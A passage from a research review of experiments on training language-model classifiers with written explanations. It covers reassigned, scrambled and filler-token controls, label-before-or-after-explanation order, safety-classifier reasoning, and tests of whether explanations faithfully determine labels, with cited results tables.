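### Reassigned explanations with natural cues

In 2022, Ross and colleagues tested the regularization idea by training on 1,000 SNLI examples with reassigned explanations, in the same format as their main experiments. They don't specify whether they shuffled within labels. If they shuffled across all labels, only about a third of the examples would have kept an explanation of the right class.

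The table shows the change from label-only fine-tuning, in points, with its standard error over five runs. The first results column is for real explanations, and the others are for reassigned ones.

| Test | BART-large, real | BART-large | BART-base | GPT-2 medium | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | +1.1 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.4 | −4.7 ± 0.8 | −2.0 ± 0.8 | −0.7 ± 0.4 |
| Edited examples | +1.8 ± 0.3 | −2.1 ± 0.5 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −2.5 ± 1.0 | −0.2 ± 0.2 |
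| HANS | +0.4 ± 0.2 | +0.9 ± 0.5 | −0.2 ± 0.4 | +1.0 ± 0.6 | +3.0 ± 1.0 |
| Hypothesis-only failures | +1.6 ± 0.4 | −1.8 ± 0.5 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −3.7 ± 1.5 | −0.8 ± 0.7 |
| Hard subset | +2.0 ± 0.9 | −2.5 ± 1.6 | −4.4 ± 1.5 | 0.0 ± 3.1 | −2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Easy–hard gap (lower is better) | −2.0 ± 1.9 | +4.2 ± 2.9 | +2.1 ± 3.8 | +0.7 ± 4.6 | +3.3 ± 2.5 |

BART-large did worse with reassigned explanations than with none on every measure except HANS. The differences on edited examples and hypothesis-only failures are more than three standard errors, but those on the hard subset and the easy–hard gap are less than two. BART-base's scores fell the most, by around 5 points on several tests, and T5-large's fell little.

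These results also help explain why real explanations did so little for some models. On the ordinary test, real explanations raised BART-base's accuracy by only 0.2 points, while reassigned ones lowered it by 4.7. Learning to write extra text may reduce a small model's accuracy, and relevant content may roughly offset that loss. This comparison may overstate both effects, because an unrelated explanation could be more harmful than neutral text of the same length.

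HANS is the exception. Reassigned explanations raised T5-large's score there by 3.0 points, while real ones lowered it by 1.1. Careless answers can't explain the gain, since random guessing scores no better on HANS than always answering "entails". The gain is consistent with the extra-supervision account but not with the content account. However, T5-large still reached only about 54.6%, and none of the other three models gained more than 1 point.

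Differences in how misleading the labels were may explain why reassigned explanations helped slightly in one study and did harm in the other. Ludan and colleagues used a cue that matched the label perfectly, so anything that weakened the influence of the labels could reduce reliance on the cue. In SNLI, the labels mostly help the model learn the task, so weakening their influence loses useful information. Other differences could also be responsible. Davinci is more than 200 times the size of the largest model in the table above, the two studies used opposite output orders, and they may have shuffled the explanations differently.

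### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Researchers can also compare accurate explanations with different content, instead of breaking the link to the input. Ross and colleagues did this on CommonsenseQA, using ECQA's explanations of the right answer, of the wrong answers and of both combined. One question asks where you would get a dog if you don't have one. The explanation of the right answer describes a pet store as a business that sells animals. The explanation of the wrong answers covers street dogs, a neighbor's pet and the uses of a rug.

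Training used 1,000 questions. The top row gives label-only accuracy on the full test set, and the other rows give the change from that accuracy, with standard errors over five runs.

| Explanations | BART-base | GPT-2 medium | BART-large | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 ± 0.3 | 30.6 ± 0.4 | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 60.4 ± 0.7 |
| Right answer | 0.0 ± 0.4 | +2.3 ± 0.3 | +2.2 ± 1.3 | +1.2 ± 0.7 |
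| Combined | −1.4 ± 0.7 | +2.6 ± 0.4 | −2.3 ± 1.1 | +1.0 ± 0.9 |
| Combined, shortened | −1.7 ± 0.4 | +3.4 ± 0.6 | −3.3 ± 0.4 | +1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Wrong answers | −3.5 ± 1.0 | +0.9 ± 0.2 | −4.1 ± 1.2 | −1.1 ± 0.6 |
| Wrong answers, shortened | −3.1 ± 0.8 | +1.1 ± 0.4 | −5.3 ± 0.3 | −1.3 ± 0.5 |

For BART-large, explaining the right answer raised accuracy by 2.2 points and explaining the wrong ones lowered it by 4.1. The other three models only partly fit this pattern, although Ross and colleagues report a similar trend in them. Of all the kinds of explanation, those of the wrong answers gave the worst results in all four models, but in GPT-2 medium every kind helped, and the combined ones helped most.

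The explanations also differ in length, averaging 29 tokens for right answers, 60 for wrong answers and 62 for the combined kind. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers cut the two longer kinds off at 96 tokens, the maximum they had used for right answers. But a 60-token explanation fits under that limit, so the shortened explanations were probably still much longer on average than those for right answers.

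Explanation length is still an unlikely cause. Shortening the explanations made BART-large slightly worse, although this may be because some of them ended mid-sentence. The models also wrote the label first, so longer explanations could only have reduced the label's share of the training loss.

Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations help more when their topic is closer to the right answer. Training on explanations of why the other options are wrong might also do direct harm, because a model that learns to write about parks and rugs after a question about buying a dog may come to favor "park" or "rug" as answers. In either case, an explanation can be accurate without being useful. On the content account, a good explanation points to the features that matter, and a list of reasons against four other options does this only indirectly.

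This experiment is better evidence about accuracy than about spurious cues, because CommonsenseQA has few such cues and every change in BART-large's easy–hard gap was smaller than its standard error. On the hard subset, explanations of the right answer raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 ± 1.0 points, and explanations of the wrong answers lowered it by 3.7 ± 1.8 points. Both changes were about the same as on the full test.

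### Naming one feature out of three

The clearest evidence that the content of explanations matters comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who trained reinforcement-learning agents, rather than text classifiers, to pick the odd one out. The agent chose among four objects in a small two-dimensional room by walking onto one. In training, color, shape and texture all pointed to the same object, so the agent could not tell from the reward which feature mattered.

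Some agents also had to predict explanations. They predicted a description of an object when they stood beside it, and a reason such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped" after they made a choice. Within each group of agents, all the explanations mentioned the same single feature. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature, and the fourth object was unique in none. The table shows how often agents chose by a given feature, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

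| Feature | Without explanations | With explanations that named this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 55.4% ± 2.6 | 95.5% ± 0.9 |
| Shape | 24.2% ± 7.6 | 87.5% ± 2.9 |
| Texture | 15.4% ± 6.7 | 86.2% ± 0.9 |

All groups received the same reward. Their explanations had the same form, came at the same points, and differed only in the feature they named, so the amount of supervision was nearly the same. Extra supervision therefore can't explain why agents that learned to write about texture chose by texture and agents that learned to write about shape chose by shape.

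The method worked because each explanation could be predicted only from the feature it described. The odd object was always unique in all three ways, but its particular color, shape and texture varied from room to room. A red object might be a triangle in one room and a different shape in the next, so the agent had to recognize the shape to write "triangle". Ludan and colleagues' reassigned explanations lack this property, because a cue that predicts the label also predicts them as well as any feature can.

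The agents already relied on color more than any other feature, and explanations that named it increased that reliance from 55% to 95%. Explanations therefore strengthen whatever feature they describe, even when that feature is a shortcut. Human explanations of text might sometimes strengthen shortcuts by accident. For instance, when a hypothesis contains "nobody", a natural explanation of the contradiction is that the premise mentions a man, so it isn't true that nobody is there. This explanation repeats the cue word, though it also uses the premise.

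Lampinen and colleagues also tested irrelevant explanations, but only on tasks where the features were not confounded in this way. In the basic task, agents given random descriptions of objects in the current room, regardless of what they were doing, learned much more slowly than agents given relevant explanations but eventually performed similarly. In a harder task, where agents had to experiment to find out which feature counted, only explanations tied to the agent's own behavior worked. Random explanations that could have come from any room did not help in either task.

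### A cleaner control for text

All three studies support some role for the content of explanations, and their agreement is more convincing because their weaknesses differ. Ludan and colleagues worked with text and strong cues, but they reported single runs and their reassigned explanations still carried the label. Ross and colleagues repeated their runs, but they used natural cues, and even real explanations barely reduced reliance on those. Lampinen and colleagues changed only the content, but in a setting far from language.

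The content of the explanations may not be the only cause of the gains. Between none and about 40% of the planted-cue gain remained when the explanations were reassigned. T5-large gained on HANS only with irrelevant explanations, and GPT-2 medium improved on CommonsenseQA with every kind of explanation. These effects are small, but we wouldn't expect them if only content mattered.

A better experiment would bring the design of the odd-one-out study to text. Take the training set in which every offensive post contains a username, and write three explanations of about the same length for each post. For the post about sports announcers they could be:

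- "This post implies that women are not competent", which gives the reason for the label.
- "This post is about who should announce sports", which is true of the post but irrelevant to the label.
- "This post mentions another user by name", which describes the cue.

All three describe the post they accompany, so none teaches the model that explanations are unrelated to the input. If the content account is right, the first should weaken the model's reliance on the cue, the second should do little and the third should strengthen it. If the extra-supervision account is right, all three should help about equally. The people who write the irrelevant explanations should not see the labels, and training a classifier on those explanations alone would show whether they reveal the label. Scrambled explanations and filler tokens would be useful additions because they remove still more of the meaning.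 Researchers have tried them mainly in studies of accuracy.

No one seems to have run this comparison, or to have repeated the reassigned-explanation control with a planted cue on a current model.

Any such experiment needs repeated runs. For two of the cues in e-SNLI, the label-only scores that Ludan and colleagues report in different tables are 9.8 and 9.2 points apart. If these differences are typical, the standard deviation of a single run is about

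√((9.8² + 9.2²) / 4) ≈ 6.7 points

Detecting a gain of 2.85 points at two standard errors would then take about 45 runs of each method, or seven or eight for each of the six combinations of cue and dataset. At the $5 to $7 per run that the researchers paid for fine-tuning, these runs would cost roughly $540 in total. Detecting the 7.4-point difference between real and reassigned explanations would take only about seven runs of each.

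## Studies of accuracy alone: the position, length and usefulness of explanations

Most studies of training on explanations measure accuracy on an ordinary test set without checking which features the model uses. They can still show whether a gain depends on the content, position or length of the explanations. They provide only indirect evidence about spurious cues, because accuracy and reliance on a cue can change independently. A natural cue usually predicts the label in the ordinary test set too, so a model that stops using it may score lower. A control that fails to raise accuracy might still reduce reliance on a cue, for example by diluting the influence of misleading labels.

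### Explanations before or after the label

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) has the most useful set of controls. Distillation trains a small "student" model on text from a larger "teacher". Here the teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which received each training question with its right answer and wrote an explanation of about 36 tokens. The students were the largest version of GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. Each trained on the answer alone, the explanation followed by the answer, or the answer followed by the explanation.

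The questions came from three multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and QuaRel. OpenbookQA covers elementary science, and QuaRel covers comparisons of physical quantities, such as whether a car meets more resistance on sand than in a parking lot. The table gives accuracy for one student on one dataset, then the average over all nine combinations of student and dataset. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for text before the label and the second for text after it.

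| Text added to the label | GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Full explanation | 67.2 / 70.9 | 69.9 / 73.2 |
| Scrambled explanation | 34.6 / 69.6 | 32.7 / 72.0 |
| 15 key words from the explanation | after only: 71.3 | after only: 74.2 |
| The same 15 words, scrambled | after only: 71.2 | after only: 73.8 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | after only: 63.8 | after only: 64.8 |

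Explanations helped both before and after the label, but they helped more after it in all nine combinations, by 0.6 to 9.0 points. The test sets have only about 500 to 1,100 questions and the researchers report no repeated runs, so chance could explain the smaller gaps, though it is unlikely to explain nine results in the same direction.

The label-first students answered before explaining, so their average gain of 8.3 points must have come from a change in the weights, not from longer output.

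Wadhwa and colleagues looked for this change inside GPT-2 by estimating the probability it assigned to the right answer at each layer, using only questions that all three versions of the model got right. In 80% of these cases, the label-first model gave the answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The explanation-first model reached the same point by layer 39 and the label-only model by layer 44. Training on explanations after the label seems to have made the answer easier to reach from the question. However, a model that follows a shortcut would also reach its answer early, so this measurement doesn't show that the model was using better features.

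The comparison of the two orders has a weakness that the researchers don't discuss. The sample explanations in their prompts to the teacher all open with the answer, and so does one of the explanations they print: "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds". A student that writes this before its label has given its answer by the fourth word, before any reasoning. If most of the explanations looked like this, the explanation-first students did little reasoning before they answered, and the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems about whether such reasoning helps.

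More recent studies have also found that explanation-first training can hurt. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 900 multiple-choice questions about videos. Reasoning before the answer lowered the model's performance, partly by making it favor the last option, while one or two sentences of explanation after the answer improved it strongly. The order can matter even without training. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that prompting GPT-4 to explain before answering made a significant difference on three datasets, mostly for the worse, but made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

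*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) attributes the harm to a mismatch between training and testing. A teacher that already knows the outcome writes the training explanations, but at test time the model has to write an explanation without knowing the outcome and then base its prediction on it. The label-first order avoids this mismatch because both teacher and student write the explanation after the label. In the same study, one version of explanation-first training also made the model give more weight to broad signs of ill health, such as retinal disorders and duodenal ulcers. Such signs aren't necessarily spurious, but a defense against cues should not push a model towards general markers and away from the details of the case.

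The best evidence for the defense comes from planted-cue experiments by Ludan and colleagues, which used only the explanation-first order. Putting the label first might preserve the gains with a smaller loss of accuracy if they came through shared weights, but it would remove them if they came from the model reading its own explanation. No published experiment seems to have trained label-first models on the same planted cues.

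### Scrambled explanations and key words

Wadhwa and colleagues also scrambled the tokens of each explanation. When the explanation came after the label, scrambling lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.2 points, so about 86% of the gain remained. Scrambling did much more harm when the explanation came before the label. GPT-2 scored 34.56% on CommonsenseQA with the scrambled text before the label and 69.56% with it after.

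With scrambled text before the label, the students scored almost exactly what random guessing would average on these three datasets, about 32%. On QuaRel, which has two options per question, all three students scored below 50%, with Gemma as low as 20.5%. They must often have failed to give a usable answer, rather than simply guessing.

When scrambled text comes before the answer, the student has to generate that text at test time and then find the answer in it, whereas scrambled text placed after the answer has already had its effect during training.

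The longer-output account predicted that scrambled text before the label would still help, which was badly wrong. The result shows only that bad text can harm accuracy far more than extra processing helps it, so the processing could still be useful. The high scores with scrambled text after the label fit both remaining accounts, since scrambling keeps the relevant words and the additional training target.

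Other controls help separate these two accounts. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of the tokens in each explanation with a blank marker. When the explanation came after the label, students kept their accuracy gain until more than about 60% of the tokens were blank, then fell back to the label-only level. When it came before the label, students with 60% of the tokens blanked did worse than label-only students. With heavy blanking, these students often wrote a long run of markers, sometimes up to the length limit.

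The researchers next kept only the 15 tokens of each explanation that mattered most to the answer. They chose these tokens by applying integrated gradients to a GPT-2 that had learned to explain before answering. This method estimates how much each input token contributes to a network's output. For the question of whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, the remaining words were roughly "because bodybuilders more strength translate throw baseball faster". Students trained on these fragments did slightly better than those trained on full explanations, even when the fragments were also scrambled.

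Grammar and logical order didn't matter, but the words "more strength" and "throw" are the content of the explanation because they give the reason this answer is right for this question. The result is therefore not evidence that explanations don't matter.

The researchers also tested words without that property. They took the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer, as measured by standard word vectors, and put those after the label instead. The gain disappeared (64.8% against 64.9%). Words from a real explanation depend on the question as well as the answer. The student can predict the substitute words from the answer alone, as with reassigned explanations, so learning them gives it no reason to read the question more carefully.

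These controls are evidence that the accuracy gains didn't come from extra supervision, since adding 15 uninformative words gave no benefit. They don't show whether uninformative text could reduce a model's reliance on a spurious cue, because testing that would require a training set with such a cue.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a paper on classifiers for unsafe prompts, lists two label-first controls missing from earlier work: a meaningless sentence as long as the explanation, and a reason taken from another example. Ross and colleagues came close to the second control by reassigning explanations in a label-first format.

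The key-word result complicates a defense that relies on human judgment, because the words people marked as relevant were not the ones that helped the students most. Wadhwa and colleagues paid crowd workers to pick up to 15 important words from each of about 2,000 QuaRel explanations. Averaged over the three students, those words raised accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 7.1 points for full explanations. The workers picked only 59% of the words that the gradient method chose, though a different interface might have changed their choices.

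However, the gradient method would be a risky replacement. It selects words by their effect on a model's answer, so if that model had learned a spurious cue and the explanations mentioned it, the method would tend to keep the cue.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are the most direct test of the longer-output account. Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to put a fixed number of them before the label. Accuracy rose, sometimes substantially, up to about 11 filler tokens, then leveled off and eventually fell. It never exceeded the accuracy of a model trained on real explanations. Extra processing may therefore account for part of the gain in the explanation-first format. But the filler tokens were also part of the target text, so the gain could also come from dilution of the label's loss.

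*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* describes a similar test on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers replaced explanations with 32 to 55 numbered blank tokens on three tasks where explanations had lowered accuracy: deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, whether two questions are duplicates, and which person a blank refers to. With the blank tokens, accuracy was about the same as after label-only training, so the harm had come from the content of the explanations, and the extra processing brought no visible benefit. Blank tokens may have helped GPT-2 but not Llama-2 because GPT-2 is smaller and was tested on a different kind of question.

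### Wrong, unrelated and shuffled reasoning

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) varied the correctness and structure of the long chains of reasoning used for training. A model trained only on reasoning that reached wrong answers averaged 63.1% accuracy across benchmarks, 3.2 points below one trained on correct samples. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the training text lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps lowered it far more.

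*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) confirms the first finding on more recent benchmarks. On math, training on wrong reasoning produced 94.7% of the gain from training on correct reasoning. For example, if correct reasoning had raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, wrong reasoning would have raised it to about 58.9%. The results in science and coding were similar.

Wrong reasoning can still be relevant. A failed solution to a geometry problem still identifies the correct angles and tries sensible steps, so most of its content is unaffected by the error. These results show that training text need not be correct, which is encouraging for model-written explanations, but they don't show that it can be irrelevant to the problem.

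*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained transformers from scratch on problems with formally checkable solution steps. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on problems unlike the training data. Both kinds beat models trained on solutions alone. This favors the extra-supervision or longer-output account over the content account, at least for networks trained from scratch on formal puzzles. Ross and colleagues found the opposite in pretrained text models, where reassigned explanations mostly lowered accuracy.

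*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) seems to bear on the same question, though it involves no training. Three large models wrote reasoning for problems in math, coding and science. The researchers altered the finished text, gave it back to the model that wrote it and made the model answer immediately. Shuffling the lines changed accuracy on competition math by one percentage point or less. When all the words were in random order, one model kept its full accuracy on math, while another fell from 91.3% to 62.2%.

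The abstract's figure of under 0.5 points lost from shuffling lines holds mainly for the math problems. On coding, shuffling lines lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek. Scrambling the words reduced OLMo's coding score from 55.9% to 0.25%, presumably because order matters more in a program than in a list of intermediate results.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested how well a model can find an answer in a text that already contains the work, and often the answer itself. Hiding every occurrence of the right answer lowered the math score by 18 points in the one model they tried it on. This does not conflict with the collapse that Wadhwa and colleagues found with scrambled text before the label. Wadhwa's student models had to learn to write scrambled text and then use it, whereas Chen's models wrote in normal order and the researchers shuffled the result.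 A model that tolerates shuffled reasoning at test time may not learn anything from it in training.

### Which tasks gain from explanations

Defenses against spurious cues mostly concern classification tasks, such as detecting offensive posts, where explanations seem to help accuracy least. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* trained Llama-2-7B on 18 datasets in seven categories, with 20,000 examples each. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the study kept only those that led to the right answer. Llama wrote its explanation before the label. At test time, it answered each question ten times, and its most common answer was scored.

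Accuracy was lower with explanations than with labels alone on 11 of the 18 datasets. The gains were mostly in arithmetic, where accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four datasets, and in school science, where it rose on two. On duplicate questions, accuracy fell by 9.2 points. A search for better training settings reduced that loss to 4.7 points, so about half of it came from the original settings. The direction of the effects stayed the same with other models, prompts and writers of the explanations.

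The researchers examined 100 examples that this model got wrong and the label-only model got right. In 75, the explanation reasoned badly or missed the point. In 23, it only restated the question. In one example, the model had to name the topic of a question about what position Willie Davis played in baseball. It wrote that the question was about a position and chose "entity" instead of "human being". Simple classification leaves little to reason about, so writing an explanation adds a chance of error and doesn't help much.

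The gain from explanations rose with the difficulty of the task. The researchers measured difficulty in three ways, and the best predictor was the accuracy of label-only training, which had a correlation of 0.93 in size with the gain. Their fitted line is

gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × (label-only accuracy)

The published equation has a plus sign in place of the minus, which is almost certainly a mistake. A plus sign would mean that explanations help most on easy tasks, which contradicts the reported trend. With the minus sign, explanations stop helping once label-only accuracy reaches 0.673 / 0.803, or about 84%. At 90%, the line predicts a loss of about 5 points.

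The exact threshold is not very reliable, because the four arithmetic datasets lie far from the rest and largely determine the line. The gain is also calculated from label-only accuracy, so a low label-only score leaves more room for improvement and tends to produce a correlation by itself. Of the other two measures, the length of Llama-2's own explanations had a correlation of 0.71 with the gain, but the length of GPT-3.5's had none. The broad pattern is still plausible, because arithmetic has intermediate steps to write down and sentiment analysis mostly doesn't.

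This matters for the defense because its users don't know whether their data contains a cue. If it doesn't, training on explanations may only lower accuracy. In Ludan and colleagues' experiments, it lowered Davinci's accuracy by 1.75 points on average when there was no cue and raised it by 6.3 points when there was a perfect one. On these averages, explanations would raise expected accuracy only if the chance of a perfect cue were above 1.75 / (1.75 + 6.3), or about 22%. Few real datasets are likely to contain a cue that strong, although a rare failure caused by a cue might still matter more than a small, regular loss of accuracy.

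The same experiments show that calibration is a better reason to use explanations on ordinary data. The researchers measured the model's confidence as the share of the ten answers that agreed. They sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of predictions. A model that is 90% confident on a set of questions and right on 70% of them has a gap of 0.20.

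Explanation training gave a smaller gap than label-only training on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five datasets with the most improvement, the gap averaged 0.059 with explanations and 0.506 without. The improvement in calibration closely followed the change in accuracy (correlation 0.97), but according to the fitted line, calibration could improve even where accuracy fell by up to about 6 points.

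Better calibration would let developers send uncertain cases to a person. But the researchers measured calibration only on ordinary test data, so a model trained on a cue might not become less confident where the cue misleads it.

### Safety classifiers with and without reasoning

Recent experiments on classifiers mostly concern content safety, where a model decides whether a user's request or another model's reply is harmful. This task is similar to detecting offensive posts. Several groups have compared training with and without written reasoning, but none planted a spurious cue. They usually report F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags.

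Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained each model on the same 127,465 examples with and without reasoning before the verdict, and repeated each run three times. Llama-3.2-1B (1.2 billion parameters) scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. T5-base (220 million) scored 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without, another case of a small model losing accuracy when it has to explain first. Na extends the conclusion to a model with 3 billion parameters, but the evidence is weaker because the comparison is between a reasoning model and a different, smaller network, not a label-only version of the same model.

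With a larger model, reasoning helped slightly. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on safety data that included reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote after seeing the correct label. They tested the fine-tuned model on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies, whose rules can contradict the training data.

| Training and output | Standard benchmarks (F1) | Custom policies (F1) |
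|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning, then label | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence, then label | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Trained both ways, label only at test time | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Trained both ways, reasoning at test time | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard benchmarks, one sentence of about 15 tokens worked as well as full reasoning of about 300. The models "trained both ways" saw half of the examples with reasoning and half without, with a marker indicating which output to give. They did as well without writing any reasoning as with it, so the benefit must have come through the weights, as in the label-first experiments. The gains are small, at 0.9 to 1.5 points. The standard deviation across repeated answers is typically under 0.5 points, but it leaves out the variation between training runs.

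Other researchers have replaced written explanations with latent reasoning, in which the model performs additional internal steps without producing text. In *RealGuard* (2026), classifiers of three sizes did better with latent reasoning than with label-only training or continued training on written explanations. The latent classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) beat the written-reasoning model it learned from in six of nine settings. These results give some support to the idea that additional processing helps. But both methods begin with supervision from written reasoning, so the gain could still come from the content of that reasoning.

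Reasoning can also hurt a classifier that must raise very few false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves accuracy in safety and hallucination detection but can reduce the share of true cases caught at strict thresholds. With false alarms limited to 1%, Na found that a label-only network caught 44.8% of harmful items while a reasoning model caught 10.1%, although the two models also differed in architecture.

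Of the tests in these studies, the custom policies come closest to testing a misleading association. A classifier that has learned to treat every slur as harmful will be wrong under a policy that allows slurs in a game. On the benchmark with the most such conflicts, Sreedhar and colleagues measured scores of 0.818 for the label-only model, 0.837 for one sentence of reasoning and 0.882 for full reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helped there, and longer reasoning helped more, unlike on the standard benchmarks. But the prompt contained the policy, so the model could use the rule that overrode its training, and no one would give it such a rule for a cue they hadn't noticed.

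## Whether the written explanation determines the label

One model was trained on data where every post with a username was offensive. Given a new post with a username, it writes "This post implies that women are not competent" and answers "Offensive". The output looks the same whether the label depends on the post's meaning or only on the "@".

An explanation that omits the username is weak evidence that the model didn't use the username. The human explanations described stereotypes and never mentioned usernames, so a model that learned to imitate them would omit usernames regardless of what determined its labels. The loss rewards matching the human text and has no term that compares the explanation with the model's computation. Ludan and colleagues don't claim that their explanations are faithful. Their evidence that the models rely less on cues comes from accuracy and prediction-cue correlations,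 which don't depend on whether the explanations are faithful.

### Two tests

The first test changes only the cue. If adding "@AnonymousCookie" to a harmless post changes the label to "offensive", the username caused the change, whatever the explanation contains. The share of labels that flip measures how much the model uses the cue. The prediction-cue correlation estimates this less directly, because it compares different posts instead of two versions of the same one.

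The flipped cases are also the right ones for checking explanations, because those are the only cases where the cue certainly affected the answer. Suppose researchers add a username to 100 harmless posts. Model A's label flips on 80, and its explanation cites the username in 60 of those. Model B's label flips on 10, and its explanations never cite the username. The disclosure rate is 75% for A and 0% for B, yet B uses the cue far less and makes only 10 undisclosed errors, compared with A's 20. Reducing a model's use of a cue is therefore different from getting it to disclose that use, and explanation fine-tuning aims only to reduce use.

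The second test changes the explanation but not the post. Researchers replace the explanation with, say, "This post does not imply anything offensive" and check whether the label changes to match. This works only when the model writes its explanation before the label. If the label doesn't change, the model based it on something else, which could be a sound reading of the post. If the label does change, the cue may still determine it by influencing the opening words of the model's original explanation.

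Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define three conditions for written reasoning *C* that comes between a prompt *P* and an answer *A*:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
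- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A username that affects the label by shaping the explanation could satisfy all three conditions. They can rule out a direct path from the prompt to the answer, but they can't show that the reasoning came from the right features.

### Whether labels and explanations use the same features

A label-first model needs a different test. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that a large model might learn to label and to explain equally well without using shared information for both, which is the hybrid rule described earlier. They looked for signs of this rule in T5-base models they fine-tuned on e-SNLI and on CoS-E, an older set of explanations for CommonsenseQA.

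In one test, researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the numerical representation of every input word. If the label became unstable while the explanation stayed good, or the reverse, separate mechanisms would probably be producing them. The researchers scored explanations by how much better a second model predicted the right label from the input and explanation together than from the input alone.

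Labels and explanations deteriorated at about the same noise level. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most between noise variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to a variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation. At 20, it produced neither a valid answer nor a valid explanation.

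The other test used gradients to find the input words that mattered most to the label and, separately, those that mattered most to the explanation. The researchers hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words and retrained the model. Hiding the words that mattered to the explanation lowered label accuracy, and hiding the words that mattered to the label damaged the explanations, in both cases more than hiding random words did.

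Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both tests as checks that a faithful model must pass but an unfaithful one could pass too. The noise test is weaker for detecting cues. Noise on every word blurs both the "@" and the insult, so a hybrid model's label and explanation could easily degrade together. The word-hiding test should do better, since hiding the username would hurt such a model's labels but not its explanations. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues planted no cue, and their criterion requires only more overlap than chance. A model could meet it while using the input's content for both outputs and a cue for the label alone.

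### Forcing the label to depend on the explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses because its second model reads only the explanation. Given human explanations alone, a model chose the right label 97.7% of the time on e-SNLI, and adding the original sentences raised this only to 98.7%. On the five-choice version of CoS-E, it scored 68.6% with the explanations alone and 80.8% when it also had the questions. When the first model in the pipeline wrote the explanations, the second scored only 45.5%.

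Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that a pipeline doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the explanation's style can give the label away.

The NILE system has a separate GPT-2 generator for each of the three labels in natural language inference. Each generator writes an explanation supporting its own label for every sentence pair, so a cue can't determine which kind of explanation is written. A second model, based on RoBERTa, then scores each explanation together with the sentence pair, and the system predicts the label whose explanation scores highest.

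Kumar and Talukdar found a flaw in this design. The scoring model could identify an entailment explanation by its style, ignore its content, and judge only whether the sentence pair looked like an entailment. To prevent this, they added training examples in which the explanation was of the correct type but came from a different sentence pair, and trained the model to score these mismatches lower. The table gives accuracy on SNLI's validation data for the version that scores each explanation separately.

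| Training | Normal input | Explanations removed | Explanations swapped within the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mismatched examples | 91.6 | 33.8 | 88.1 |
| With mismatched examples | 91.3 | 33.8 | 35.3 |

Removing the explanations reduced both versions to chance, but the first version lost only 3.5 points when the explanations were swapped, so it hardly used their content. Deleting the explanations therefore shows only that the model needs something in that position, not that it uses their content.

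Making the label depend more on the explanation lowered accuracy only slightly on familiar data. On the SNLI test set, NILE scored 90.7% to 90.9%, compared with 91.5% for a similar model that picked the label first and 86.2% for a pipeline like the one Camburu and colleagues built. On MNLI, which it had not trained on, NILE scored about 73% and the label-first model 79%.

NILE could still rely on a cue. The scoring model receives the original sentences, so it could check that an explanation mentions the same people and objects as the pair, then choose among the three explanations because the hypothesis contains "nobody". Such a model would fail when given swapped explanations, as NILE does. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other biases could remain after their fix, and they did not test the system on examples where a cue points to the wrong label.

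A newer method increases dependence without any training. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, has the model calculate its answer probabilities twice, once from the question *q* and its own reasoning *r*, and once from the question alone. The two are then combined:

adjusted p(y) ∝ p(y | q, r) × [p(y | q, r) / p(y | q)]^α

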